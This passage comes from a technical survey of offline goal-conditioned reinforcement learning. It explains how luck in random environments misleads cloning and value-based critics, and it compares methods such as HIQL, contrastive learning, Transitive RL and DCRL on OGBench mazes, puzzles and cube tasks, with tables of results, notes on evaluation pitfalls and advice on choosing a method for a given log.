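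- the agent's starting states and commands cover every state and command that matters for success;
- the best action is unique in each of those situations.

Neither condition is needed if each round includes some random actions, roughly as online Decision Transformers do. In both settings, the analysis explicitly bounds the loss in terms of how far the environment is from deterministic.

The result doesn't extend to environments that are already random, where the success rate can change abruptly. Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's original proposal reserved this procedure for deterministic environments and suggested commands based on expected returns for random ones.

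An agent can remove the effect of luck by repeatedly training only on runs that reached their intended goal. This method, called reward-weighted regression, converges to the best policy even when outcomes are random. In the chute example, each round multiplies the odds of jumping by 0.1, so the chance of jumping falls from 90% to 47% after one round, 8% after two and 1% after three. But the method discards most of the data, and each further round needs new runs. An offline learner can't collect them, so its chance of jumping stays at 47%.

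### States that only lucky runs reach

Luck also distorts which states a clone trains on. Suppose a lucky drop lands the agent in a small room beside E, and it must still walk through a door. That room appears in 9 of the 19 successful runs (47%). The clone can copy the jump but can't control where it lands, so it reaches the room in only 4.7% of its attempts.

Russo warns against confusing these two sets of visits. He measures the gap by taking, at each state, the ratio of visits in successful runs to visits by the perfect clone. The largest ratio is M, which is 10 in this example. In a deterministic world, his bound on a trained clone's error is √(Δ/2), where Δ is again the excess loss. Here the bound becomes √(M × Δ/2), which is about three times as large.

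The clone also isn't trained to reach a goal from states that successful runs never visit. In this example, it ends up in F in 43% of its attempts to reach E, and training contains no example from F with that goal. If F had a way back that no logged run had used, the clone would not have learned to take it.

### How luck misleads reward maximisers

Methods that learn the best achievable value can do worse than behavioural cloning, because some of them treat every outcome in the log as one the agent could have chosen.

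Quasimetric learning is the clearest case. Each logged step from one state to another caps the distance from the first to the second at 1. The lucky drops therefore put E one step from A, while the walk through B takes two. If the fit is exact, one lucky drop has the same effect as nine, no matter how many runs ended in F.

Value-only methods, which learn the value of a state without a separate critic for actions, make a milder version of this error. If the chute is the only exit from a state, the state's true value for goal E is 0.1, but an expectile with κ = 0.9 fitted directly to the values of the next states settles at 0.5. The expectile gives extra weight to high values in order to favour good actions, but here the high values are due to luck.

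Implicit Q-learning averages over outcomes before it favours the better actions, which should prevent this, but relabelling can reintroduce the problem. With OGBench's goal mixture, about 50 in every 1,000 training examples of the chute move have E as their goal because the drop succeeded. Another 27 have E because it was drawn at random, and only about 3 of those landed there. The critic averages over all 77 and values the chute at about 0.7, so it would rank the chute above a safe route of five moves, which is worth 0.66.

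A contrastive critic uses the same relabelled goals without this bias, because it estimates how often each state followed a move and its training doesn't pick out the best outcome. After a chute move, its positive examples are E one time in ten and F nine times in ten, so it learns a density of 0.1 for E. The walk through B has a density of 0.9 for E, so a policy that takes the highest-scoring exit always walks.

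Luck can still distort success rates estimated from small samples. If the log contains 20 different risky actions, each tried once with a one-in-ten chance of success, about two will have succeeded, and counting alone would give each of those two a 100% success rate. When states and actions are continuous, the log rarely contains the same action twice, so the estimate depends on the network averaging over similar cases.

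### The maze with teleporters

OGBench includes a maze built to test this. It is the same size as the large maze but contains black holes, and an agent that enters one comes out of a randomly chosen white hole. One of the three white holes is in a dead end. The table shows success rates in both mazes for agents trained on logs of long runs.

| Method | Ant, large maze | Ant, teleporters | Point, large maze | Point, teleporters |
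|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 24 | 26 | 29 | 25 |
| Implicit V-learning | 16 | 39 | 45 | 45 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 34 | 35 | 34 | 24 |
| Quasimetric | 75 | 35 | 86 | 4 |
| Contrastive | 83 | 53 | 39 | 24 |
| HIQL | 91 | 42 | 58 | 18 |

With the ant, contrastive learning came first at 53%, although HIQL had led in the ordinary maze. Park and colleagues conclude that value-only methods such as HIQL and quasimetric learning struggle with randomness because they are optimistic. They also conclude that contrastive learning is more robust, probably because it fits a Monte Carlo value. Quasimetric learning's fall from 86 to 4 in the point maze closely matches this account.

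Other rows fit less well. Contrastive learning itself lost 30 points with the ant. Implicit V-learning is also a value-only method, yet it scored no worse with teleporters than without them and was the best method in the point maze. HIQL uses the same kind of value function, so its losses probably come partly from its two-level policy, though nobody has tested this explanation. The upper level learns to propose subgoals that logged runs reached, and some of those runs got there through a lucky teleport.

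Contrastive learning's lead also depends on the log. On ant logs of short runs, it scored 31, against 39 for implicit V-learning and 36 for HIQL. On logs of random exploration, it scored 20, against 32 for implicit V-learning and 34 for HIQL. On logs of long runs with camera images, it led again, scoring 48 to HIQL's 37.

### Proposed remedies

GoFAR does not relabel goals, so it avoids false demonstrations like those in the chute example. Ma and colleagues tested it on a reaching task with random noise added to every action, collecting a new random log at each noise level. They gave GoFAR the plain success reward so that all methods had the same information. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, GoFAR's return held steady while every other method's fell. At 1, the gap widened, and Actionable Models, which relabels with goals from other runs, collapsed. At 1.5, GoFAR declined about as much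 as the rest.

This is a gentler test than the chute, because an arm that drifts off course can correct itself on the next step. GoFAR's weights can also depend on luck, because the version that uses only the logged next state gives a lucky drop more weight than an unlucky one. That version's formula is exact only when moves have predictable results.

*You Can't Count on Luck* proposes a three-stage method, ESPER, which replaces the result of a run with the average result of similar behaviour.

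1. A network sorts the logged runs into groups. Training favours groups that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises groups that help a second network to predict the next state.
2. A program averages the return within each group.
3. A clone learns to act with its group's average as the command, instead of the run's own return.

In the chute example, the groups would be the runs that jumped, which average 0.1, and the runs that walked, which average 1. A clone asked for 1 would always walk.

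The paper compares ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, the bootstrapping method that keeps its value estimates low. The best possible score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with three actions | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, erratic opponent | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding puzzle | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

In the gamble, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so a perfect clone conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. The Connect Four result is less certain, because the paper reports at most 0.2 for the Decision Transformer in its text but 0.8 in its table. On 2048, increasing the log from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not help the Decision Transformer.

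ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its first stage trains two networks adversarially, which makes training sensitive to its settings. The experiments cover only returns, and averaging makes less sense for goals because rooms E and F have no average. A goal-reaching version could use the probability of reaching the goal as its command, but the learner would then have to estimate that probability for each action, as a critic does.

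## Comparing the trained agents

The only sure way to compare two agents trained on the same log is to run both, and the details of the test can change which one performs better.

### OGBench's protocol

Under OGBench's protocol, an agent trains for a million gradient steps. After every 100,000 steps, it attempts each of the task's five start–goal pairs 50 times. Its score is the average over the last three evaluations, a total of 750 attempts. Park and colleagues train each method eight times from random starting weights, or four times if the agent sees camera images, and report the mean and standard deviation.

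The repeated runs matter because the same method can succeed or fail depending on its starting weights. On a 4 × 4 button puzzle with camera images, HIQL averaged 60 over four runs with a standard deviation of 41, so at least one run must have come close to failing completely, and a single run could have given almost any score.

Each method also gets a similar amount of tuning, because careful tuning alone can produce large gains. On the large ant maze from D4RL, the older benchmark, Park and colleagues obtained higher scores than an earlier paper had reported: 41 rather than 20 for cloning, 64 rather than 30 for implicit Q-learning, and 79 rather than 54 for contrastive learning. Comparing a new method only with the older numbers would have credited it with those gains.

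This tuning needs trial runs, which an engineer with only a log cannot make. The settings vary a lot between tasks. In *Transitive RL*, Park and colleagues used an imitation penalty of 0.1 for the humanoid mazes and 10 for the large point maze. Benchmark scores therefore measure how well a method does after tuning, which is usually better than it will do on a first attempt with a real log.

### Ways a score can mislead

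**A single test goal.** Many earlier papers used D4RL's ant mazes, each with one fixed start and goal. On one of D4RL's large-maze datasets, implicit Q-learning scored 64 and quasimetric learning 37. On OGBench's version of the same maze, which has five start-goal pairs, they scored 34 and 75. The data may explain some of this reversal, because D4RL's designers built their datasets around the one task, while OGBench's datasets cover the whole maze.

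Some papers report the highest score an agent reached during training. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% throughout, and a researcher tests it at ten points with 50 attempts each. Each measurement has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of the ten will be about 61% on average. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2024) used this rule and reported scores of 52 and 53 for quasimetric learning on two D4RL logs. Park and colleagues averaged the last three evaluations and got 37 and 38. The two groups also used different code, so the reporting rule may not explain the whole gap.

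Park and colleagues reran the standard methods with nearly the original settings, but with goals that contain only the relevant coordinates instead of the whole state. On the task of moving a single cube, contrastive learning's score rose from 19 to 63, and implicit Q-learning's rose from 68 to 95. A new method tested with simplified goals and compared with the published whole-state scores could therefore look three times better even if the method itself were no improvement.

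Simplified goals can also hurt a method. In the large point maze, quasimetric learning fell from 86 to 7 in the rerun, even though the state is just a position and the goal contained the same information as before. A quasimetric network needs states and goals in the same form, so the researchers copied its values into a second network that accepts simplified goals and trained the policy on the copy. That extra step is the most likely cause, because Yamada and colleagues later trained quasimetric learning on the same log and got 88.

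### The first results

The table gives OGBench's first results, published in 2025. The first four rows are averages over groups of tasks, with the number of tasks in brackets. The locomotion logs consist of long runs.

| Task | Clone (GCBC) | Contrastive | Implicit Q-learning | Quasimetric | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (8) | 9 | 38 | 24 | 27 | 59 |
| Manipulation (9) | 2 | 7 | 34 | 1 | 10 |
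| Locomotion from images (6) | 3 | 38 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Manipulation from images (9) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 41 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 8 | 60 | 27 | 21 | 89 |
| One cube | 6 | 19 | 68 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 2 | 3 | 95 | 1 | 12 |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 4 | 84 | 4 | 0 | 53 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle, from images | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73 |

No method did best on every type of task. HIQL did best in locomotion, largely because of its two-level policy. Among the single-level methods, contrastive learning led in locomotion and implicit Q-learning led in manipulation, by a wide margin in both cases. Implicit V-learning did best in the simulated drawing tasks.

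Much of this split comes from how the data were collected. In the mazes, a trained policy walked to one random goal after another with a little noise added to its movements. Its behaviour after each logged action was therefore close to a good agent's, so a critic that predicts the logged future ranks actions well. Bootstrapping, by contrast, must pass values back one step at a time, over as many as 1,000 steps for the ant and 3,000 for the humanoid. The pattern has exceptions. When the ant had to dribble a ball across an open arena, implicit Q-learning scored 50 and contrastive learning scored 23.

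The manipulation logs come from scripts that moved cubes or pressed buttons at random, and the routes to a goal are shorter. The 3 × 3 puzzle shows how this affects the methods. Pressing a button flips its colour and those of its neighbours, and the robot has to turn one pattern of colours into another. Pressing the same button twice changes nothing, so the robot can reach any pattern by pressing the right subset of the nine buttons once each.

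A critic that perfectly estimated the future-state density of the goal under random pressing would be enough to solve the puzzle. Suppose a press takes 33 steps, so that γ = 0.99 per step becomes about 0.72 per press, and five of the nine buttons still need pressing. If the agent presses one of those five and then continues at random, the density is 3.6 times higher than if it had first pressed one of the other four. However many buttons remain, a useful press at least doubles the density compared with a useless one, so an agent that always took the action with the highest density would never press a wrong button.

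Those densities are hard to learn from the log, which contains 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, with roughly 30,000 presses in total. The puzzle has 512 patterns, which gives about 262,000 pairs of a start and a goal. Each pair appears in the log fewer than two times on average, and the presses between start and goal are random. Bootstrapping only requires learning what each press does in each pattern. There are 512 × 9 = 4,608 such cases, and each occurs six or seven times on average. This is probably why implicit Q-learning scored 95 and contrastive learning scored 3.

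Results on a second log of the same puzzle support this explanation. The scripts that produced it corrected their movements as they went and added larger random noise, so the log covers more states. Contrastive learning scored 30 on it and HIQL 51, while implicit Q-learning stayed at 94.

### Camera images

In the ant mazes, contrastive learning loses little when the agent sees images instead of the state. It scored 83 with states and 84 with images in the large maze, and rose from 16 to 47 in the giant one. In the large maze, implicit Q-learning fell from 34 to 4 and quasimetric learning from 75 to 0. Park and colleagues think this is because contrastive learning is fundamentally a way of learning representations. In the humanoid mazes with images, however, no method scored above 1.

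HIQL did better at manipulation with images than with states. With a single cube, it scored 89 from images and 15 from states. Its upper level proposes subgoals in a learned representation, and in the image tasks, training the lower-level policy also shapes that representation. Park and colleagues suspect the representation explains the difference, but found that the same extra training did not help with state inputs.

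### Logs of a billion steps

The first results come from logs of one to five million steps. Park and colleagues tested Transitive RL on the billion-step logs from their earlier study, in which the standard methods had still performed poorly with more data.

The main comparison was between Transitive RL, one-step bootstrapping and Monte Carlo regression. Monte Carlo regression fits the value of a goal j steps ahead directly to γʲ, so it learns how long the logged runs took. All three methods used the same networks, goals and procedure for extracting a policy. The researchers tuned only the strength of the imitation penalty separately for each one. Each method had four training runs and 15 attempts per pair of start and goal. The scores for the clone, contrastive learning and implicit Q-learning come from an earlier paper and use only the final evaluation.

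In 2026, Jeon and Lee reused these scores, added two cube tasks and tested DCRL, which trains on short pieces of a run before long ones. The four-cube log has 100 million steps, and the others have a billion each.

| Method | Giant humanoid maze | 4 × 5 puzzle | 4 × 6 puzzle | Four cubes | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow clone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrastive | 62 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
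| Implicit Q-learning | 3 | 20 | 17 | 41 | 0 |
| One-step bootstrapping | 3 | 19 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| Tuned n-step bootstrapping | 78 | 92 | 53 | 21 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo regression | 79 | 47 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| DCRL (2026) | 93 | 100 | 87 | 37 | 5 |
| HIQL | 25 | 12 | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| SHARSA | 42 | 90 | 55 | 74 | 15 |

In the giant humanoid maze, predicting how long the logged runs took worked as well as Transitive RL. One-step bootstrapping almost always failed, but the same loss scored 78 with a larger n. OGBench had left open whether implicit Q-learning does badly in locomotion because of its optimistic loss or because of bootstrapping itself. In this maze the cause appears to be the length of the chain of estimates, because the optimistic loss worked once the chain was shorter.

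The result for Monte Carlo regression reverses on the puzzles. On the 4 × 5 puzzle it scored 47, while Transitive RL scored 97. The maze log comes from a policy that walked purposefully, so its runs are not much longer than necessary. In the puzzle log, random pressing reaches most patterns by a roundabout route, so a learner that copies those durations misjudges how far away a goal is.

Monte Carlo regression still did far better on the puzzles than contrastive learning, which scored 1 and 0. Both methods learn only from what happened later in the same run, so how a method learns to predict later events in the logged data can matter as much as the choice to predict them. The comparison is not exact because the contrastive scores come from the earlier paper.

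The averages also hide variation between start-goal pairs and between runs. Implicit Q-learning's 20% on the 4 × 5 puzzle is the average of 100% on the easiest start-goal pair and 0% on the other four. One-step bootstrapping's 19% comes from 84% on the easiest pair and between 2% and 4% on the rest. A score of 20% might therefore mean that a method solves only an easy case. Contrastive learning's 62% in the maze has a standard deviation of 42, which is what three runs at about 83% and one at 0% would give.

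Transitive RL loses its advantage on tasks of ordinary length. Over ten standard OGBench tasks with simplified goals, it averaged 55, compared with 54 for implicit Q-learning and 38 for contrastive learning. The split between locomotion and manipulation remained: contrastive learning scored 85 in the large ant maze and 5 on the 3 × 3 puzzle, while implicit Q-learning scored 37 and 98. Whole-state goals therefore did not cause the split, although they had widened the gap on the single cube.

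### What changed in 2026

DCRL leads on three of the five tasks. It beats n-step bootstrapping, its closest comparison, on all five. Both methods have a setting n that the researchers chose for each task. DCRL's lead over Transitive RL is less certain. Jeon and Lee report a score of 79 for Transitive RL in the giant humanoid maze in their main comparison but 52 to 54 in a later one, so DCRL leads there by either 14 points or about 40.

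Cube tasks remain hard for methods with a single-level policy. SHARSA, which proposes intermediate goals and picks among them with a critic, scored 74 with four cubes and 15 with eight. Transitive RL and Monte Carlo regression scored close to zero, possibly because both train only on goals from later in the same run. Four cubes can be arranged in so many ways that the requested arrangement may not appear in any run that passes near the start. That would also explain why implicit Q-learning, which draws some goals from the whole log, did better, scoring 41.

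In other work from 2026, Yamada and colleagues returned to OGBench's ordinary logs and the mazes where most of the first methods had failed. They tested ReQRL, their quasimetric method, against eight others. Two of these are from 2025, option-aware temporal abstraction and graph-assisted stitching, which plans over a graph of states. The table shows the new scores beside OGBench's first results for the giant mazes with logs of long runs.

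| Method | Point, first results | Point, 2026 | Ant, first results | Ant, 2026 | Humanoid, first results | Humanoid, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 27 | 26 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Quasimetric | 68 | 73 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| HIQL | 46 | 6 | 65 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| Option-aware abstraction | not run | 83 | not run | 35 | not run | 95 |
| Graph-assisted stitching | not run | 86 | not run | 47 | not run | 86 |
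| ReQRL | not run | 91 | not run | 77 | not run | 86 |

The best score in the giant humanoid maze rose from 12 to 95 on the same log of four million steps. That is slightly above the score DCRL reached with a billion steps. The four highest-scoring methods in that maze, one of which is not shown here, all learn from logged data in more than one stage or over more than one step at a time. The 95 and DCRL's score come from different protocols, but they suggest that changing how an agent breaks up a long route can help as much as a log 250 times larger.

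The settings do not match OGBench's exactly. Yamada and colleagues used ten training runs instead of eight, scored only the final evaluation, and gave their own critic a selection of the goal's coordinates. They report that their reruns of older methods largely match the published scores, but HIQL's score fell from 65 to 7 in the giant ant maze and from 46 to 6 in the giant point maze. This affects the comparison in the giant ant maze, where ReQRL leads the first published HIQL score by 12 points and the rerun by 70. In the humanoid maze, the new methods are far enough ahead that the choice of HIQL score does not matter.

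Dutenhefner and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol, with eight training runs and 50 attempts per pair. Their 25-point gain over HIQL is a 73% relative improvement, so HIQL must have averaged about 34 and their method about 59, which leaves much of the benchmark unsolved.

### From simulation to real robots

All of these comparisons used simulation, and there is little evidence from physical robots. GoFAR succeeded at turning a valve with a real three-fingered robot, but this one short task is weak evidence about performance in mazes or on arranging several cubes.

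OGBench differs from a real workshop in ways that make its tasks easier. The physics is the same in the log and in the test, and the agent never meets a new kind of object. In the image tasks, the designers made the robot's arm transparent so it would not hide anything. A cube counts as placed when its position is right, whichever way it is turned. Success rates also don't measure damage along the way. In the giant humanoid maze, Yamada and colleagues found that option-aware abstraction reached its goal more often than ReQRL but touched a wall in 9% of its steps, compared with 7% for ReQRL.

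Rankings may not carry over to a different robot either. Yamada and colleagues put a simulated car, which cannot step sideways, in the same giant maze. Option-aware abstraction, which had scored 95 with the humanoid, scored 3 with the car, while graph-assisted stitching scored 40 and ReQRL scored 60.

Jeon and Lee also tested their method on CALVIN, a simulated kitchen-like workspace in which a robot arm must complete four different subtasks in a row. The log has 1,239 runs that were not recorded for any particular task. DCRL finished all four subtasks in 8% of attempts. The best method with a two-level policy did so in 3%, and no other single-level method ever did.

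OGBench's most useful result for anyone recording a real log may be the effect of noise in the data. Park and colleagues varied how much random noise the scripts added to their movements. On the single-cube task, success fell from 99% to 6% when there was no noise. An expert who always moves perfectly never visits the states that an imperfect agent will get into, so the log doesn't show how to recover from them. Park and colleagues suggest that people who collect robot data may need to prioritise variety over skill. More noise doesn't always help, though. On the two-cube task, implicit Q-learning scored 40 on the smoother log and 23 on the noisier one.

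### Choosing a method for a log

An engineer with a log can narrow the choice by considering how the data was collected. The table gives a starting point for each kind of log, with the evidence for it. A log may fit more than one row.

| The log | Start with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long, skilled runs towards many goals | A contrastive or other Monte Carlo critic | Contrastive learning led the single-level methods in locomotion, 38 against 27 |
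| Random or aimless behaviour, goals a few hundred steps away | Implicit Q-learning, with some goals from the whole log | 95 on the 3 × 3 puzzle, against 3 for contrastive learning |
| Random behaviour, goals many hundreds of steps away, a very large log | DCRL or n-step bootstrapping | 87 and 53 on the 4 × 6 puzzle, against 13 for one-step bootstrapping |
| Short runs that the agent has to combine | A bootstrapped critic and a two-level policy, with some goals from the whole log | On short runs in the large ant maze, HIQL scored 67 and no other method more than 18 |
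| Actions with random outcomes | A critic that averages over outcomes, such as a contrastive one | Quasimetric learning collapsed in the point maze with teleporters |
| Several good actions in the same situation | A flow clone, with a critic that picks among its proposals | Sampling tripled implicit Q-learning's score on the 4 × 4 puzzle |
| Camera images | Contrastive learning for navigation, HIQL for handling objects | 84 in the large ant maze and 73 on the 3 × 3 puzzle |

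The table does not list a plain clone as a final choice because it did worse than the best critic in almost every group of tasks. A clone is still worth training first, because it takes little compute and shows how well imitation alone performs. If it is a flow policy, it can also later propose actions for a critic to choose from.

The first two rows depend on how purposeful the logged behaviour was. An engineer who doesn't know this can quickly check by taking pairs of states from the same run and comparing the time the run took between them with the shortest time the task should need. If the ratio is close to 1, the log contains good routes and a critic of the logged behaviour is probably enough. If the runs take five or ten times as long as necessary, the critic has to find better routes than the logged ones, which calls for bootstrapping.

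The evidence does not show which method to use when the rows conflict. One example is a log of short runs with random outcomes. Combining runs requires a critic that favours the best logged behaviour, but such critics can overvalue actions that succeeded by luck. In the ant maze with teleporters and short runs, no method in OGBench's first results reached 40% success. The newest methods for long tasks do not yet solve this problem, because DCRL, Transitive RL and quasimetric methods all assume that actions have predictable results. Logs of long tasks with many objects are also difficult. Methods that propose intermediate goals do best on these, but even SHARSA succeeded in only 15% of its attempts with eight cubes.

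If the engineer can do a few trial runs, they are most useful for choosing between two critics, one that predicts the logged future and one that estimates the best achievable value. The engineer can use either critic to pick actions from the same frozen clone, so only the critics need training. A small number of trials gives only a rough comparison, though. If one agent truly succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, the difference measured from 15 trials each has a standard error of 18 percentage points, almost as large as the difference itself. With 50 trials each, the standard error is about 10 points.
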